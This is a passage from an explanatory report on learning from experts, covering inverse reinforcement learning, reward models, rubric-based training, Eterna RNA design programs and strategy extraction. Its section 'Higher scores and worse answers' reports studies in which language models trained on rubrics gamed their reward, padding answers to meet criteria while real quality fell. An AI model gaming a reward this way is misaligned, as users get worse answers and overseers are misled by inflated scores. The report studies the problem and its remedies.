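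A more basic difficulty appears when nobody knows what errors the expert makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, meaning whatever turns a person's aims into actions, biases included. A log shows only the product. Consider some explanations of Dana's ticket log, in which she puts everything in the general queue on Friday afternoons:

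- She wants tickets to reach the right team and is good at it, except when she is tired.
- She wants exactly what she does in every situation, including the general queue on Fridays, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants tickets to go astray and is almost perfectly bad at it.
- She wants nothing in particular and acts out of habit.

All four predict the same actions, so a longer log can't show which is right. But a program that is supposed to help her should do very different things depending on which one is.

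Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. The explanation in which Dana never errs and the one in which she acts purely from habit each need little more than a description of what she does. The realistic explanation has to describe both her aims and her lapses, so it is probably more complicated. The explanation in which she wants tickets to go astray is about as simple as the realistic one, because it only reverses both her aims and her competence. This part of the argument is not fully formal, since measuring simplicity requires choosing a "reasonable" computer language, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

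The result is less discouraging for practical work than it may sound. Dana's manager could easily assume that she isn't a failed saboteur, and Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. But somebody has to supply that assumption. If the engineers get it wrong, for instance by treating one of Dana's bad habits as a preference, they won't be able to detect the mistake from the log.

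### Ways to narrow it down

Watching the expert in more than one environment can help separate explanations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that, if the expert follows a version of the exponential formula, demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. For the driver above, records from before and after a toll change would show whether the toll matters. They wouldn't separate time from scenery, because neither changed. To separate those, the program would need records from a week when roadworks slowed route A.

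Engineers who can choose the environments could pick those that best distinguish between possible explanations of the expert's behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to do this when only a fixed set of environments is available and demonstrations are expensive. This suits work where changing the set-up costs much less than an expert's time, as it would in a simulator. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that more environments don't necessarily help with their problem, because a person can be biased in all of them.

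Facts about the expert's circumstances can also rule out explanations. If the driver's employer refunds all tolls, the toll probably isn't the reason for choosing route A.

Asking the driver may be the quickest way to find out what they are aiming at. "Would you still take A if B were free?" is a better question than "Why do you take A?", because people can be sincerely wrong about their reasons, as the shoppers were when they explained their choice of identical stockings. The driver's answer is still a prediction, so someone should check it against what the driver does if the toll is removed.

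People also often find it easier to compare two results than to produce a good one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, gives this as a reason developers of language models collect comparisons from users and paid raters. The developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores each reply, with essentially the formula from the route example. If 73 percent of raters prefer one reply to another, the preferred reply's score should be about 1 higher. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce replies that score well. The survey counts this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, although the raters judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it.

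### Language models that learn from expert answers

When developers have expert answers, they usually apply behavioural cloning by *fine-tuning* a language model on them, which means training it further to predict each next word of the answer. Researchers have recently tried to learn more from the same answers by inferring what makes them good.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) does this by training a language model against a critic. The model receives a question, reasons about it and writes an answer. The critic has to tell the model's answer from the expert's, and the model earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. As the model improves, the critic has to find subtler differences. This method avoids the need for a program that can check whether an answer is correct, which reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems typically relies on. However, the critic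 could learn to rely on superficial features, such as the typical length of the experts' answers, much as a cloned driver can learn from the brake light.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) compares this kind of inverse method with plain fine-tuning. Both make the expert's answers as probable as possible, but the inverse method also requires the model's policy to be the best one for some reward function. The paper argues that this should help in new situations, because the model can depart from the demonstrations in ways that still serve the expert's intention. The calculation is harder, though, since the program has to search for a reward function and, within that search, for the best policy under it.

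The paper also repeats the argument that a clone's errors can grow with the square of the task's length, but Foster and colleagues' results suggest that this need not apply to fine-tuning.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) narrows the contrast further. It shows that, under standard assumptions about how language models generate text, fine-tuning on expert answers is mathematically equivalent to one form of inverse reinforcement learning. A fine-tuned model therefore contains an implicit reward for each word, which the paper extracts and uses for further training. If this is right, both fine-tuning and inverse reinforcement learning learn some reward from the answers, and any practical advantage of the more elaborate methods probably comes from letting the model practise. A model that is scored on its own answers can learn to avoid mistakes that never appear in the experts' work.

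A developer can also use an explicit reward model to filter answers, which a clone can't do by itself. According to the 2025 survey, the developer can have a language model write several answers and keep only those the reward model scores highly, without any further training.

These arguments don't establish how much better the results will be than those from fine-tuning. A fair comparison would give both methods the same expert answers and computing time, then test them on kinds of questions the experts never covered, where inferring the experts' aim is supposed to help.

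As with cloning, mistakes that all the experts share are a problem. A program that infers their aims can easily take such a mistake for something they want.

### Writing the standard down

Experts can also write a rubric that states what they are looking for, so the system doesn't have to infer it. For HealthBench, an open benchmark for medical chatbots, physicians wrote rubrics for grading a model's replies in 5,000 health conversations. The conversations fall under seven themes, and the rubrics cover five aspects of quality. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the benchmark's developers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries.

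According to the survey, the best models doubled their average score within a year. But their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Because a patient gets only one reply, worst-case performance may matter more than the average.

A rubric of this kind is easier for a physician to write than a procedure, because it only has to list what a good reply to a particular patient would include, not explain how to compose one. However, somebody must still decide whether a reply meets each criterion. If two physicians disagree about whether a reply "explains the risks clearly", no grader can agree with both, so unclear criteria make a rubric's scores less reliable.

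### Higher scores and worse answers

Developers can use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the usual method. For each question, someone writes a list of weighted criteria. The model writes several answers, and another language model judges which criteria each one meets. Each answer's reward is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. This extends reinforcement learning to subjects like medicine, where there is often no single correct answer to check against.

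Suppose Dana writes this rubric for replies to customers who can't log in:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says whether there is an outage and when it should end | 4 |
| Links to the password reset page | 2 |
| Asks which browser the customer uses | 2 |
| Apologises | 1 |
| Offers a phone call | 1 |

During an outage, a good reply such as "Our login server is down and should be back by three" scores 4 out of 10. A reply that adds an apology, a reset link, a question about browsers and an offer to call scores 10, although resetting the password won't help and the question wastes the customer's time. Dana would never send the longer reply. It would not have occurred to her to include things that don't apply, so she didn't write an instruction to leave them out.

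*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result from training models on rubrics for medical consultations. The answers' coverage of the relevant points rose by five points, while their appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half of its starting value. This happened with both sizes of model and in every repetition. Two other language models then compared pairs of answers from the trained and untrained models without any rubric. One chose the untrained model's answer in about two thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all of them.

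Part of the problem can be a judge that gives credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a better judge reduces these errors but doesn't solve the problem. In a medical experiment with a strong judge, a panel of three leading language models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when grading with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when comparing them without it. Training can raise a rubric score while reducing qualities the rubric doesn't list, such as accuracy, relevance and brevity.

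In both studies the judges without rubrics were language models, and physicians might have rated the longer answers more favourably. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used judges from different model families, and their results pointed in the same direction. The loss looked smaller when the judge came from the same family as the one that had supplied the training reward, so a developer who checks a model with the judge that trained it may underestimate the loss.

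Training on rubrics can help up to a point. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, a separate measure of quality rose and then declined, while the rubric score kept improving. A developer could stop near the peak but would need that separate measure to find it. Inferred rewards have the same weakness. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier work in which training too hard on a learned reward model eventually lowered the true quality of the answers.

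Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to succeed with a fixed template. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that the scores for some aspects of quality fall as the total score rises, because models concentrate on aspects that many criteria cover. The paper proposes comparing answers on each aspect separately, so that many criteria about completeness can't outweigh a few about clarity.

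Xia and colleagues try to infer missing criteria from overall judgements of which answer is better, because hiding or rebalancing existing criteria can't supply one that nobody wrote. At the ticket desk, a program would detect that Dana keeps preferring short replies that score 4 out of 10 on her own rubric. It could then propose a criterion about leaving out irrelevant advice, and Dana could decide whether that is what she meant.

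## Which does better when both are tried on the same skill?

The fullest comparison comes from the RNA design game EteRNA (now spelled Eterna). Its players wrote down their strategies, the game logged their moves, and researchers built design programs from both. In the most direct test, the written strategies did better than imitation of the moves. But the test gave the strategies an advantage, and later programs have outperformed both with almost no knowledge from players.

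Most of these tests use the Eterna100, a set of 100 target shapes of increasing difficulty that players picked in 2016. A program has to find a sequence that ViennaRNA, a standard folding program, predicts will fold into the target shape. Unlike the laboratory rounds behind EteRNABot, these tests involve no real molecules. A computer can check any answer, and the best players have solved all 100 puzzles, so each is known to have a solution. When the set came out, the best of six existing programs solved 54.

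### Copying players' moves

Koodli and colleagues trained two neural networks for their program EternaBrain. One predicts where a player will make the next change, and the other predicts which nucleotide the player will put there. The networks receive roughly what the player sees: the current sequence, the shape ViennaRNA predicts for it, the target shape and the energies.

The researchers first trained networks on 1.8 million moves made by players of all levels on 12 of the most-played puzzles. The networks did no better than chance on moves held back from training, and they couldn't solve even the easiest puzzle in the Eterna100, a simple hairpin. The researchers suspected that the players had used too many different strategies, or had clicked around without one. So they tried again with about 30,000 moves by 72 experts, who had each solved at least 3,000 puzzles. These moves came from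 78 puzzles that teach the game's main strategies.

| Training data | Test data | Right nucleotide (chance: 33%) | Right location (chance: 2–3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves by all players | Other moves on the same puzzles | 34% | 2.1% |
| Moves by 72 experts | Other moves by the same experts on the same puzzles | 51% | 34% |
| Moves by half the experts | Moves by the other half | 38% | 11% |
| Expert moves on half the puzzles | Expert moves on the other half | 26% | 2.3% |

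In the second row, the network picked the right location a third of the time, about ten times as often as chance would. But the researchers had split the moves at random, so the network had already seen other moves from every puzzle in the test. Its advantage disappeared on new puzzles, which suggests it had learned what experts do in particular puzzles and little that carried over to others.

The 26 percent in the last row is below the 33 percent expected by chance, but this may not mean much. The 33 percent assumes that a player always changes the nucleotide to one of the other three. The network could also predict the current nucleotide, and a random guess among all four would be right 25 percent of the time.

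### Six strategies on a small puzzle

The networks could solve some short puzzles alone, but they left obvious mistakes, such as two nucleotides that cannot pair where the target needs a pair. Koodli and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which applies six strategies that Eterna teaches new players.

Here is an invented puzzle with 20 nucleotides. The target has two short *stems*, which are stretches of paired nucleotides. Between the stems is an *internal loop*, with two unpaired nucleotides on each side, and at the end is a *hairpin loop* of four unpaired nucleotides, where the chain turns back on itself. Reading along the chain, the pieces are:

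outer stem (3), internal loop (2), inner stem (3), hairpin loop (4), inner stem (3), internal loop (2), outer stem (3)

The first nucleotide of each stem pairs with the last on its other side, the second with the second-last, and so on.

| Strategy | What it changes | Sequence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | GAA AA AAA AAAA UCU AA UUC |
| 1. Fix bad pairs | The middle of the inner stem has A opposite C, which can't pair, so C becomes U | GAA AA AAA AAAA UUU AA UUC |
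| 2. Strengthen the ends | Every pair next to a loop becomes G–C, the strongest pair | GAG AA GAG AAAA CUC AA CUC |
| 3. Boost the internal loop | The first nucleotide on each side becomes G | GAG GA GAG AAAA CUC GA CUC |
| 4. "Super boost" | In a loop with two nucleotides on each side, both sides become UG | GAG UG GAG AAAA CUC UG CUC |
| 5. Boost the hairpin loop | Its first nucleotide becomes G | GAG UG GAG GAAA CUC UG CUC |
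| 6. Flip pairs | In a stem that still misfolds, a pair swaps sides, here A–U to U–A | GAG UG GUG GAAA CAC UG CUC |

The sixth strategy is useful here because the two stems had become identical, so the left side of the outer stem, GAG, could have paired with the right side of the inner stem, CUC. After the flip, those two sides no longer match.

The table shows what happens if the program accepts every change. In practice, it runs ViennaRNA after applying a strategy and keeps the new sequence only if the predicted shape is closer to the target than before.

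Some of these strategies reflect how ViennaRNA models RNA as much as how RNA itself behaves. Koodli and colleagues explain that the super boost exploits a special value that current energy models give to neighbouring G and U nucleotides, and that the hairpin boost exploits a similar quirk. Players had discovered these boosts by experimenting in the game.

### Twenty, fifty and sixty-one

On the Eterna100, the networks alone solved 20 puzzles and the six strategies alone solved 50. Running the networks first and the strategies afterwards solved 61.

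The copied moves therefore added something the strategies lacked. The strategies alone couldn't solve a puzzle called U, which has several short stems and loops right next to each other, but the combined program could. Neither stage could solve Hard Y, which contains a rare feature that players call a zigzag. Few players use the trick needed to stabilise a zigzag, so the trick was missing from both the training data and the list of strategies.

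The score of 61 is probably a little high, because the networks choose their moves partly at random. The researchers ran the program five more times on the puzzles it had solved. It solved 42 of the 61 every time and about 55 in an average run. A fresh run on all 100 might also have solved some puzzles that the first run missed. The combined program still does better than the strategies, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

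The gap between 20 and 50 is harder to interpret because the program discarded any change from the strategies that didn't bring the shape closer to the target, while the networks' moves stood whether or not they helped. The networks made up to three moves for every nucleotide in the puzzle. A fairer comparison would check every copied move with ViennaRNA too, or apply the strategies without checking them.

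The two sources also differed in how much work people had already put into them. Players had tried out many strategies over several years and created tutorial puzzles to teach them, and the developers then made those puzzles the standard course for newcomers. The log contained every false start and left out some of the most skilled work. Koodli and colleagues note that players often solve a hard puzzle by building smaller puzzles from its parts, or by calculating which sequences could work, and the game logs neither. If a player makes ten correct changes in a row after such a calculation, the log records the changes but not the reason for them.

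The networks also received only the current state of the puzzle, while many strategies take several moves. When A is opposite C, the current state doesn't show whether the player is halfway through replacing the pair. Adding the previous moves to the input might help, as Koodli and colleagues suggest, but it would also risk the copycat problem, in which a clone mostly learns to repeat what the player just did.

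### Learning from finished designs

For *SentRNA*, Shi, Das and Pande (2018) trained networks on players' solutions and ignored the moves that led to them. Many players had told them that the process was much longer and more convoluted than filling in a puzzle from start to finish. Players put in provisional nucleotides and change them later. Shi and colleagues worried that a network trained on these moves would learn to make changes it then had to undo, and might get stuck in a loop.

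Their program instead fills in an empty puzzle one position at a time. At each position, the network takes as input the nucleotide's partner, its neighbours and a few more distant positions, and predicts what a player's finished design would have there. If the result doesn't fold correctly, a second stage tries random series of changes, including two kinds of boost from the players' tutorials.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
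|---|---|
| Network alone | 47 |
| Network, then changes to pairs | 72 |
| Network, then changes to G–C pairs only | 74 |
| Network, then changes to pairs and unpaired positions, including boosts | 78 |

The rows where the second stage changes only pairs are the most informative, because that stage contains none of the players' boosts. The networks must have learned many of these boosts from the solutions, and adding them by hand solved only a few more puzzles. Adding them sometimes did harm. One large puzzle needs the super boost in many places, and the network put it there, but random boosts then overwrote it.

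These results suggest that a record of experts' finished work can be more useful than a record of the steps they took. The comparison with EternaBrain is imperfect, though, because the networks had different designs and were given different puzzles. SentRNA's scores also count a puzzle as solved if any of 154 separately trained models solved it.

Whether the models learned a strategy also depended heavily on which positions their inputs included. In a hairpin loop of four nucleotides, players usually make the first one G. Of the 306 models whose inputs included the position at the far end of the loop, 99.7 percent learned to do this, compared with only 2.4 percent of the 328 models without it. Without that position, the start of the loop looked much like other places where players use A. Shi and colleagues had found the useful positions by measuring which pairs of nucleotides tend to vary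 together across players' solutions.

The models also had trouble with rare strategies. They seldom learned an advanced boost that uses two U nucleotides, since few players use it and most of the training puzzles don't need it. A program can use a rare trick as soon as one expert writes it down, whereas a network may need many examples of it, with inputs that show when it applies. Shi and colleagues expected training only on the best players' solutions to help.

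They also tried 63 target shapes from outside the game, many of them from natural RNA. SentRNA solved 57, or 53 without the written boosts. The best earlier program, ERD, solved 54. ERD starts from pieces of natural RNA sequences, which may be a better guide to natural shapes than game solutions are.

### A player's own program

*An unexpectedly effective Monte Carlo technique for the RNA inverse folding problem* (Portela, 2018) describes NEMO, a program by the Eterna player Fernando Portela. He wrote down strategies from his own play and from other players' guides, then built a search around them.

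Portela suspected that SentRNA was missing something by ignoring how players reached their solutions. His example is Snowflake 4, which only 45 of the game's 250,000 registered players had solved by 2018. The fastest of them needed 345 changes, almost 200 more than it takes to fill in a valid sequence. Shi and colleagues would see most of those extra changes as noise, while Portela thought they probably contained valuable information about how to search.

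He looked through the logs himself and wrote rules for the patterns he found, rather than training a network on the moves. On one difficult puzzle, for instance, experts aimed 82.8 percent of their changes at misfolding nucleotides, and NEMO has a rule that does roughly the same.

NEMO works like this:

1. It goes through the target shape, filling in pairs first and unpaired positions afterwards. At each position it tries every option. For each one, it completes the rest of the design at random and scores the result.
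2. It picks the option that led to the best score and moves on to the next position. It also remembers the best complete design so far, so a later unlucky guess can't lose it.
3. If the finished design doesn't fold correctly, it finds the misfolded nucleotides and others that could be causing the problem, such as the pairs that close a neighbouring loop. It chooses some of these to redesign and starts again, up to 2,500 times.

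In step 1, NEMO guesses at random using written odds, which Portela set by judgement rather than by training. For a pair, it chooses G–C 60 percent of the time, A–U 33 percent and G–U 7 percent, with some exceptions. For most unpaired positions it chooses A 93 percent of the time, and at the edges of loops it follows the players' boosts.

The score in steps 1 and 2 combines two measurements. The first is the number of pairs that differ between the predicted shape and the target, which can be very misleading near a solution. Portela shows a design in which 24 pairs still differed, although changing a single nucleotide would have solved the puzzle. So NEMO also measures how much more energy the sequence has in the target shape than in its preferred shape. This difference tends to fall more steadily as a player gets close to a solution.

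With up to five attempts per puzzle, NEMO solved 95 of the 100, far more than either network program. In Portela's own tests, trying again and building on earlier attempts mattered more than any one piece of the players' advice. With a single attempt per puzzle, NEMO solved an average of 92.1. Removing one of its parts, such as some of the heuristics, lowered that average by only about 3 to 6 puzzles. The average fell to 76.7 when NEMO didn't keep its best design so far, and to 43.8 when it had to stop after its first complete design.

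NEMO's strategies were useful outside NEMO. According to *Generalized Nested Rollout Policy Adaptation with Limited Repetitions* (2024), a different search program that used the main part of these strategies also reached 95.

### Testing the programs again

Koodli later worked with another group to compare the main programs side by side. In *Redesigning the Eterna100 for the Vienna 2 folding engine* (2021, preprint updated March 2025), Koodli, Rudolfs and colleagues gave every program one processor core and up to 24 hours per puzzle. Some scores were lower than the original papers had reported, mainly because the researchers counted attempts differently.

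| Program | Score | What counts as solving a puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| SentRNA, original paper | 78 | Any of 154 models solves it |
| SentRNA, retest | 69 | Any of 20 models solves it |
| NEMO, original paper | 95 | It succeeds within five attempts and 24 hours |
| NEMO, original paper | 92.1 | Average over 30 single attempts |
| NEMO, retest | 92 | It succeeds within 2,500 rounds and 24 hours |

The number of models can make a large difference. If each model has an independent 2 percent chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of 154 models solves it is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁴, or about 96 percent. With 20 models, it is 33 percent. Real models share many weaknesses, so the true difference is smaller.

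The EternaBrain paper gives still higher figures, 80 for SentRNA and 98 for NEMO, which probably come from other versions of those two papers.

### When the folding model changed

The main purpose of the retest was to see what happens when the game's energy values change. Eterna had long used version 1 of ViennaRNA. Version 2 has updated energy values, under which 19 of the 100 puzzles appear to have no solution. Players redesigned those 19 with as few changes as they could. Deleting a single nucleotide from a loop made Teslagon, one of the hardest, solvable.

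With the new puzzles and the new folding program, EternaBrain fell from 60 to 49, SentRNA from 69 to 68 and NEMO from 92 to 86. These figures understate the effect of the new folding program, because the 19 redesigned puzzles are easier than the ones they replaced. It is better to compare both folding programs on the revised set:

| Design program | What it uses from players | Solved with version 1 | Solved with version 2 |
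|---|---|---|---|
| EternaBrain | Moves and written strategies | 65 | 49 |
| SentRNA | Solutions and written strategies | 72 | 68 |
| NEMO | Written strategies | 93 | 86 |
| LEARNA | None (reinforcement learning) | 72 | 69 |
| RNAinverse | None (random search) | 19 | 20 |

LEARNA also solved three fewer puzzles, even though it learned from its own RNA designs, without human solutions. Version 2 may be a bit harder for most programs, in which case we can conclude little from SentRNA's loss of four. NEMO's and especially EternaBrain's losses are too large to explain this way.

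The players' boosts are an obvious possible cause, because they depend on details of the energy model. In the retest, the super boost and the hairpin boost are among the features whose energies differ between versions. A strategy that players developed to exploit version 1 could easily be useless or harmful in version 2.

The researchers also retrained the networks in EternaBrain and SentRNA using version 2, which changed their scores by one puzzle at most. They concluded that the problem lies mainly in other parts of the programs, such as the written rules, or in the players' moves and solutions. Retraining couldn't fix the moves and solutions, because it only recalculated the energies and predicted shapes that the networks receive. The networks still learned to imitate people playing with version 1, and too few moves existed from people playing with version 2. So the retest doesn't show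 whether the written strategies or the logs went out of date faster.

In principle, the written strategies should be easier to repair. An experienced player could check each boost on NEMO's list against the new energy values and delete the ones that no longer help, perhaps in an afternoon. Thousands of people would have to play the game again to repair the log. But the retest ran NEMO's rules unedited, so it is unknown how much of the lost performance an edit would recover.

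### Solving the puzzles without the players

Later programs have solved all 100 puzzles with very little advice from players. Cazenave (2025), in *Eterna is Solved*, reports that the search program Montparnasse solved the whole original set using the older energy values. DesiRNA, from another group, has also solved all 100.

Montparnasse builds a sequence by drawing each nucleotide or pair at random. Every option has a learned weight w and a fixed bias β, and the program chooses option a with probability

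P(a) = e^(w(a) + β(a)) / Σ e^(w(b) + β(b))

where the sum covers all the options b at that position. After each batch of attempts, the program raises the weights of the choices in its best sequence and lowers the rest. It therefore learns from its own results on the puzzle in front of it, not from anybody's games.

The biases are the only advice it starts with. In the 2025 version, β is 5 for G–C pairs in either direction and for an unpaired A, and 0 for everything else. All the weights start at zero. Since e⁵ is about 148, each direction of G–C starts with a probability of 148 / (148 + 148 + 4), or 49 percent, and an unpaired A with 148 / (148 + 3), or 98 percent. Eterna players would recognise these biases, which include none of the players' boosts.

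The program needed a lot of computing to make up for that. Cazenave ran 200 copies at once for up to a day, and 120 of them solved one of the hardest puzzles. In the retest, NEMO ran on a single core for the same time, so 100 against 92 is not a fair comparison.

A newer version is much faster. In *The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design*, Cazenave (2026) gave Montparnasse and DesiRNA 100 parallel processes each and 30 minutes per puzzle. Over five runs, Montparnasse solved a median of 96 puzzles and DesiRNA solved a median of 90. With more time, Montparnasse can solve the rest.

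Part of the improvement in this version comes from more detailed biases, several of which are close to the players' strategies. One favours G at the start of a longer hairpin loop. Cazenave worked out the size of this bias by calculating the energy of all 1,024 possible loops of five nucleotides. With A at the far end, G was the most probable first nucleotide, at 52 to 65 percent depending on the pair that closes the loop. Another bias favours G and U inside loops with two nucleotides on each side, which is where players put the super boost. Players found these patterns by trial and error, but a computer can derive them from the energy model, and could do so again whenever the model changes, without further play.

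This rediscovery wasn't entirely independent, because earlier programs in the same line of research had used NEMO's strategies, which gave Cazenave a good idea of where to look.

A program can also learn its biases from examples. *Learning a Prior for Monte Carlo Search* (2024) counts which choices appear in 85,232 natural RNA sequences from a public database, then uses those counts to guide a search on the Eterna100. Such a bias may well be better than a handwritten one, but that wouldn't show that copying players works, because no player made those sequences.

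The RNA results therefore give limited support to written procedures. In 2018, the players' strategies helped NEMO solve hard puzzles with modest computing. They later proved replaceable, largely because ViennaRNA can check any design automatically, so Montparnasse can make hundreds of thousands of attempts at a puzzle and learn from every failure. Nobody could do that at Dana's ticket desk, where a colleague has to take time to check whether a ticket went to the right team, and each mistake affects a customer.

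### A dungeon and a road

NetHack is a computer game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon and has to start again after dying. A full game can take tens of thousands of moves. In a 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, the median score of hand-written bots was over four times that of neural networks. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) investigated the gap in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*.

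Many of the networks in the competition had learned by reinforcement learning, so it wasn't a test of imitation. Researchers then recorded about 100,000 games by the winning bot, AutoAscend, which gave networks some three billion moves to copy. Piterbarg and colleagues changed the bot's code so that it also logged which strategy it was following at each moment. Networks trained with this extra information played better than earlier ones but still much worse than the bot. Piterbarg's team concluded that larger networks and more data would not be enough to match it.

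The expert in this case is a program, AutoAscend, and every rule it follows is in its code, so it has no tacit knowledge in the human sense. It also produced far more demonstrations than any person could, but copying its moves still lost much of its skill. One likely reason is that the bot keeps track of things that are no longer on the screen, such as what appeared on an earlier level, and an ordinary log of screens and moves doesn't include that memory.

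Rules also had an early lead in driving, but it is smaller now. The nuPlan benchmark uses recordings of real traffic to test *planners*, the part of a self-driving system that determines where the car should go. Dauner and colleagues built a planner from simple rules for *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). It follows the middle of the lane, simulates the next few seconds with several different speeds and positions, scores each version for safety and progress, and picks the best. In simulated driving it scored about 92 out of 100, while the best imitation planner in their comparison scored in the low seventies.

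The same researchers found that predicting a human driver's path and driving well are different skills. A network that was very good at matching the recorded path drove poorly when it had to control the car. Similarly, in the driving game, the clone that predicted better drove worse.

Learned planners soon caught up. The 2024 PLUTO paper reported that its planner, trained mainly by imitation, narrowly beat the rule-based planner in simulations where the other cars repeat their recorded movements. PLUTO was trained on altered traffic scenes as well as the original recordings, so that it would depend less on misleading clues. The winning version also used hand-written rules to check the network's proposed paths before choosing one.

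## Can a written procedure be recovered from logs?

Portela read through Eterna players' logs himself and wrote rules for the patterns he found. If a program could do this, experts wouldn't have to explain their methods, and people could still read the rules. Researchers have tried to automate this in a planning game and a virtual kitchen, and with language-model agents that write skill files from records of their own attempts.

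A short rule has to leave something out, so the main question is its *fidelity*, meaning how closely it reproduces the behaviour it is supposed to describe. A rule with low fidelity can still sound right and even be good advice.

### From clicks to a flowchart

In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) tested their method, AI-Interpret, on a game in which a monkey climbs a tree. The tree has six paths to the top and 12 places with hidden rewards or penalties. The player can click on a place to see what it holds, but each click costs a dollar. Playing well depends on choosing which places to click and when to stop.

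A computer can calculate the best way to click, but the resulting policy covers more than 16 million possible states of knowledge, far too many to read as a table. AI-Interpret looks for a short rule that does nearly as well:

1. It starts from recorded rounds played by the policy (64 in the main tests).
2. It describes each click by its answers to a long list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the place is on the top level. The researchers wrote about 40 basic questions, which a program combined into 14,206.
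3. It sorts similar clicks into clusters and ignores any cluster with less than 2.5 percent of the clicks. It ranks the others by their size and by how well the questions describe them.
4. It searches for a rule, with at most five conditions in a row, that allows the recorded clicks and rejects worse ones.
5. It plays 100,000 simulated rounds by that rule, and accepts the rule if it earns at least about 70 percent of what the original policy earns.
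6. If no rule passes, it discards the lowest-ranked cluster and goes back to step 4.

In one version of the game, the largest rewards are at the top of the tree. The method's rule for this version is to click top-level places until a 48, the highest possible reward, appears, and then stop. This rule earns 39.17 points per round, compared with 39.97 for the full policy. The researchers turned each rule into a flowchart by hand.

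The method works because it discards clusters. In ten runs on each of 12 test problems, AI-Interpret found a rule every time. The older method it builds on, which has to explain all the clicks at once, found one in only 26 of the 120 runs. AI-Interpret's rules achieved 87 percent of the best possible return on average, but they were found using only about 59 percent of the recorded decisions. They therefore summarise how to play well, but describe the original policy much less completely.

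### Did the flowcharts help people?

Skirzyński and colleagues ran four online experiments. In the first three, some people had a flowchart and others had no help. In the fourth, the comparison group received feedback after each round.

| Where the large rewards are | People | Clicks that fit the flowchart, without and with it | Score, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the top | 157 | 47% and 74% | 33.25 and 36.80 |
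| Near the start | 146 | 45% and 66% | 22.85 and 24.45 (not significant) |
| Equal at every level | 119 | 34% and 54% | 4.00 and 6.20 |
| All three versions, compared with feedback | 440 | 35% and 50% | 14.25 and 20.10 |

All the figures are medians. The flowchart made little difference when the large rewards were near the start, probably because most people look there first anyway.

The rise in fitting clicks is partly due to the bonuses, which rewarded the flowchart groups for following the flowchart and the other groups for their score. The higher scores are more convincing, because the flowchart groups scored better without being paid to.

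The fourth experiment is a weaker test than it looks. People got feedback on whether their first move was on the best path, but not on whether they had clicked on sensible places. Better feedback might have narrowed the gap. People also had the flowchart in front of them while they played, so the experiments don't show how much they would remember without it.

### Starting from people's own clicks

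The demonstrations in those experiments came from a calculated policy, so they lacked the inconsistencies that arise when people get tired or change their minds. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2021) extended the method to logs of people playing the same kind of game. Its program, Human-Interpret, first sorts people's click sequences into groups and fits a statistical model to each group. It then generates new clicks from each model, runs AI-Interpret on them, and translates the resulting rules into English using a prepared dictionary. It repeats this with different numbers of groups and keeps the set of strategies that best fits the data.

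One strategy illustrated in the paper is to click unseen places at the far end of the tree until a 48 appears. Another begins with a clear instruction to click the places nearest the start, but its next instruction is to stop, or to click some random places and then stop. The program writes this second instruction when its vocabulary can't describe what people did next, so a reader can at least see where the description is incomplete.

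Researchers had previously studied such logs by hand and identified 79 strategies. Human-Interpret found four, and its descriptions were about as easy to understand as the handwritten ones. This could save researchers a lot of time, but the four strategies covered only half of the relevant cases.

Someone also has to write the list of basic questions that the method uses. The tree game has only a few kinds of places and rewards, so a few dozen questions cover much of it. At Dana's ticket desk, the list would need a question such as "Does this customer sound as if they are about to leave?", and a program would have to answer it. A language model could probably help answer such questions, but people would need to check its answers too.

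### Choosing one useful tip

Workers often need only a few corrections, so they may not want a full procedure. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) looked for the single tip that would help people most. Players in their game manage a virtual kitchen. They assign chopping, cooking and plating to workers with different skills and try to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible.

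The researchers recorded 183 people playing with a full staff and 172 who also had to play without the chef. They also used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play well. They used it to obtain Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward if a player takes action a in situation s and then plays as well as possible. A player loses one point per step, so an action that wastes three steps has a Q three points lower than the best action.

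A tip has the form "if this condition holds, take this action". To score a tip, the program goes through the logged games and replaces the player's action wherever the tip applies. It then adds up

Σ Q(sₜ, a′ₜ)

where a′ₜ is the tip's action if the tip applies and the player's own action if not. It does this for every candidate tip and picks the one with the highest average total.

Suppose one tip would change 300 logged decisions and save a tenth of a step each time, while another would change 20 and save three steps each time. The first saves 30 steps in total and the second saves 60, so the program picks the second. A program that looked for the most frequent difference between the players and the network would pick the first.

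The calculation assumes that players would still get into roughly the same situations if they followed the tip. If a tip changes the whole course of the game, the old logs are a poor guide to its value.

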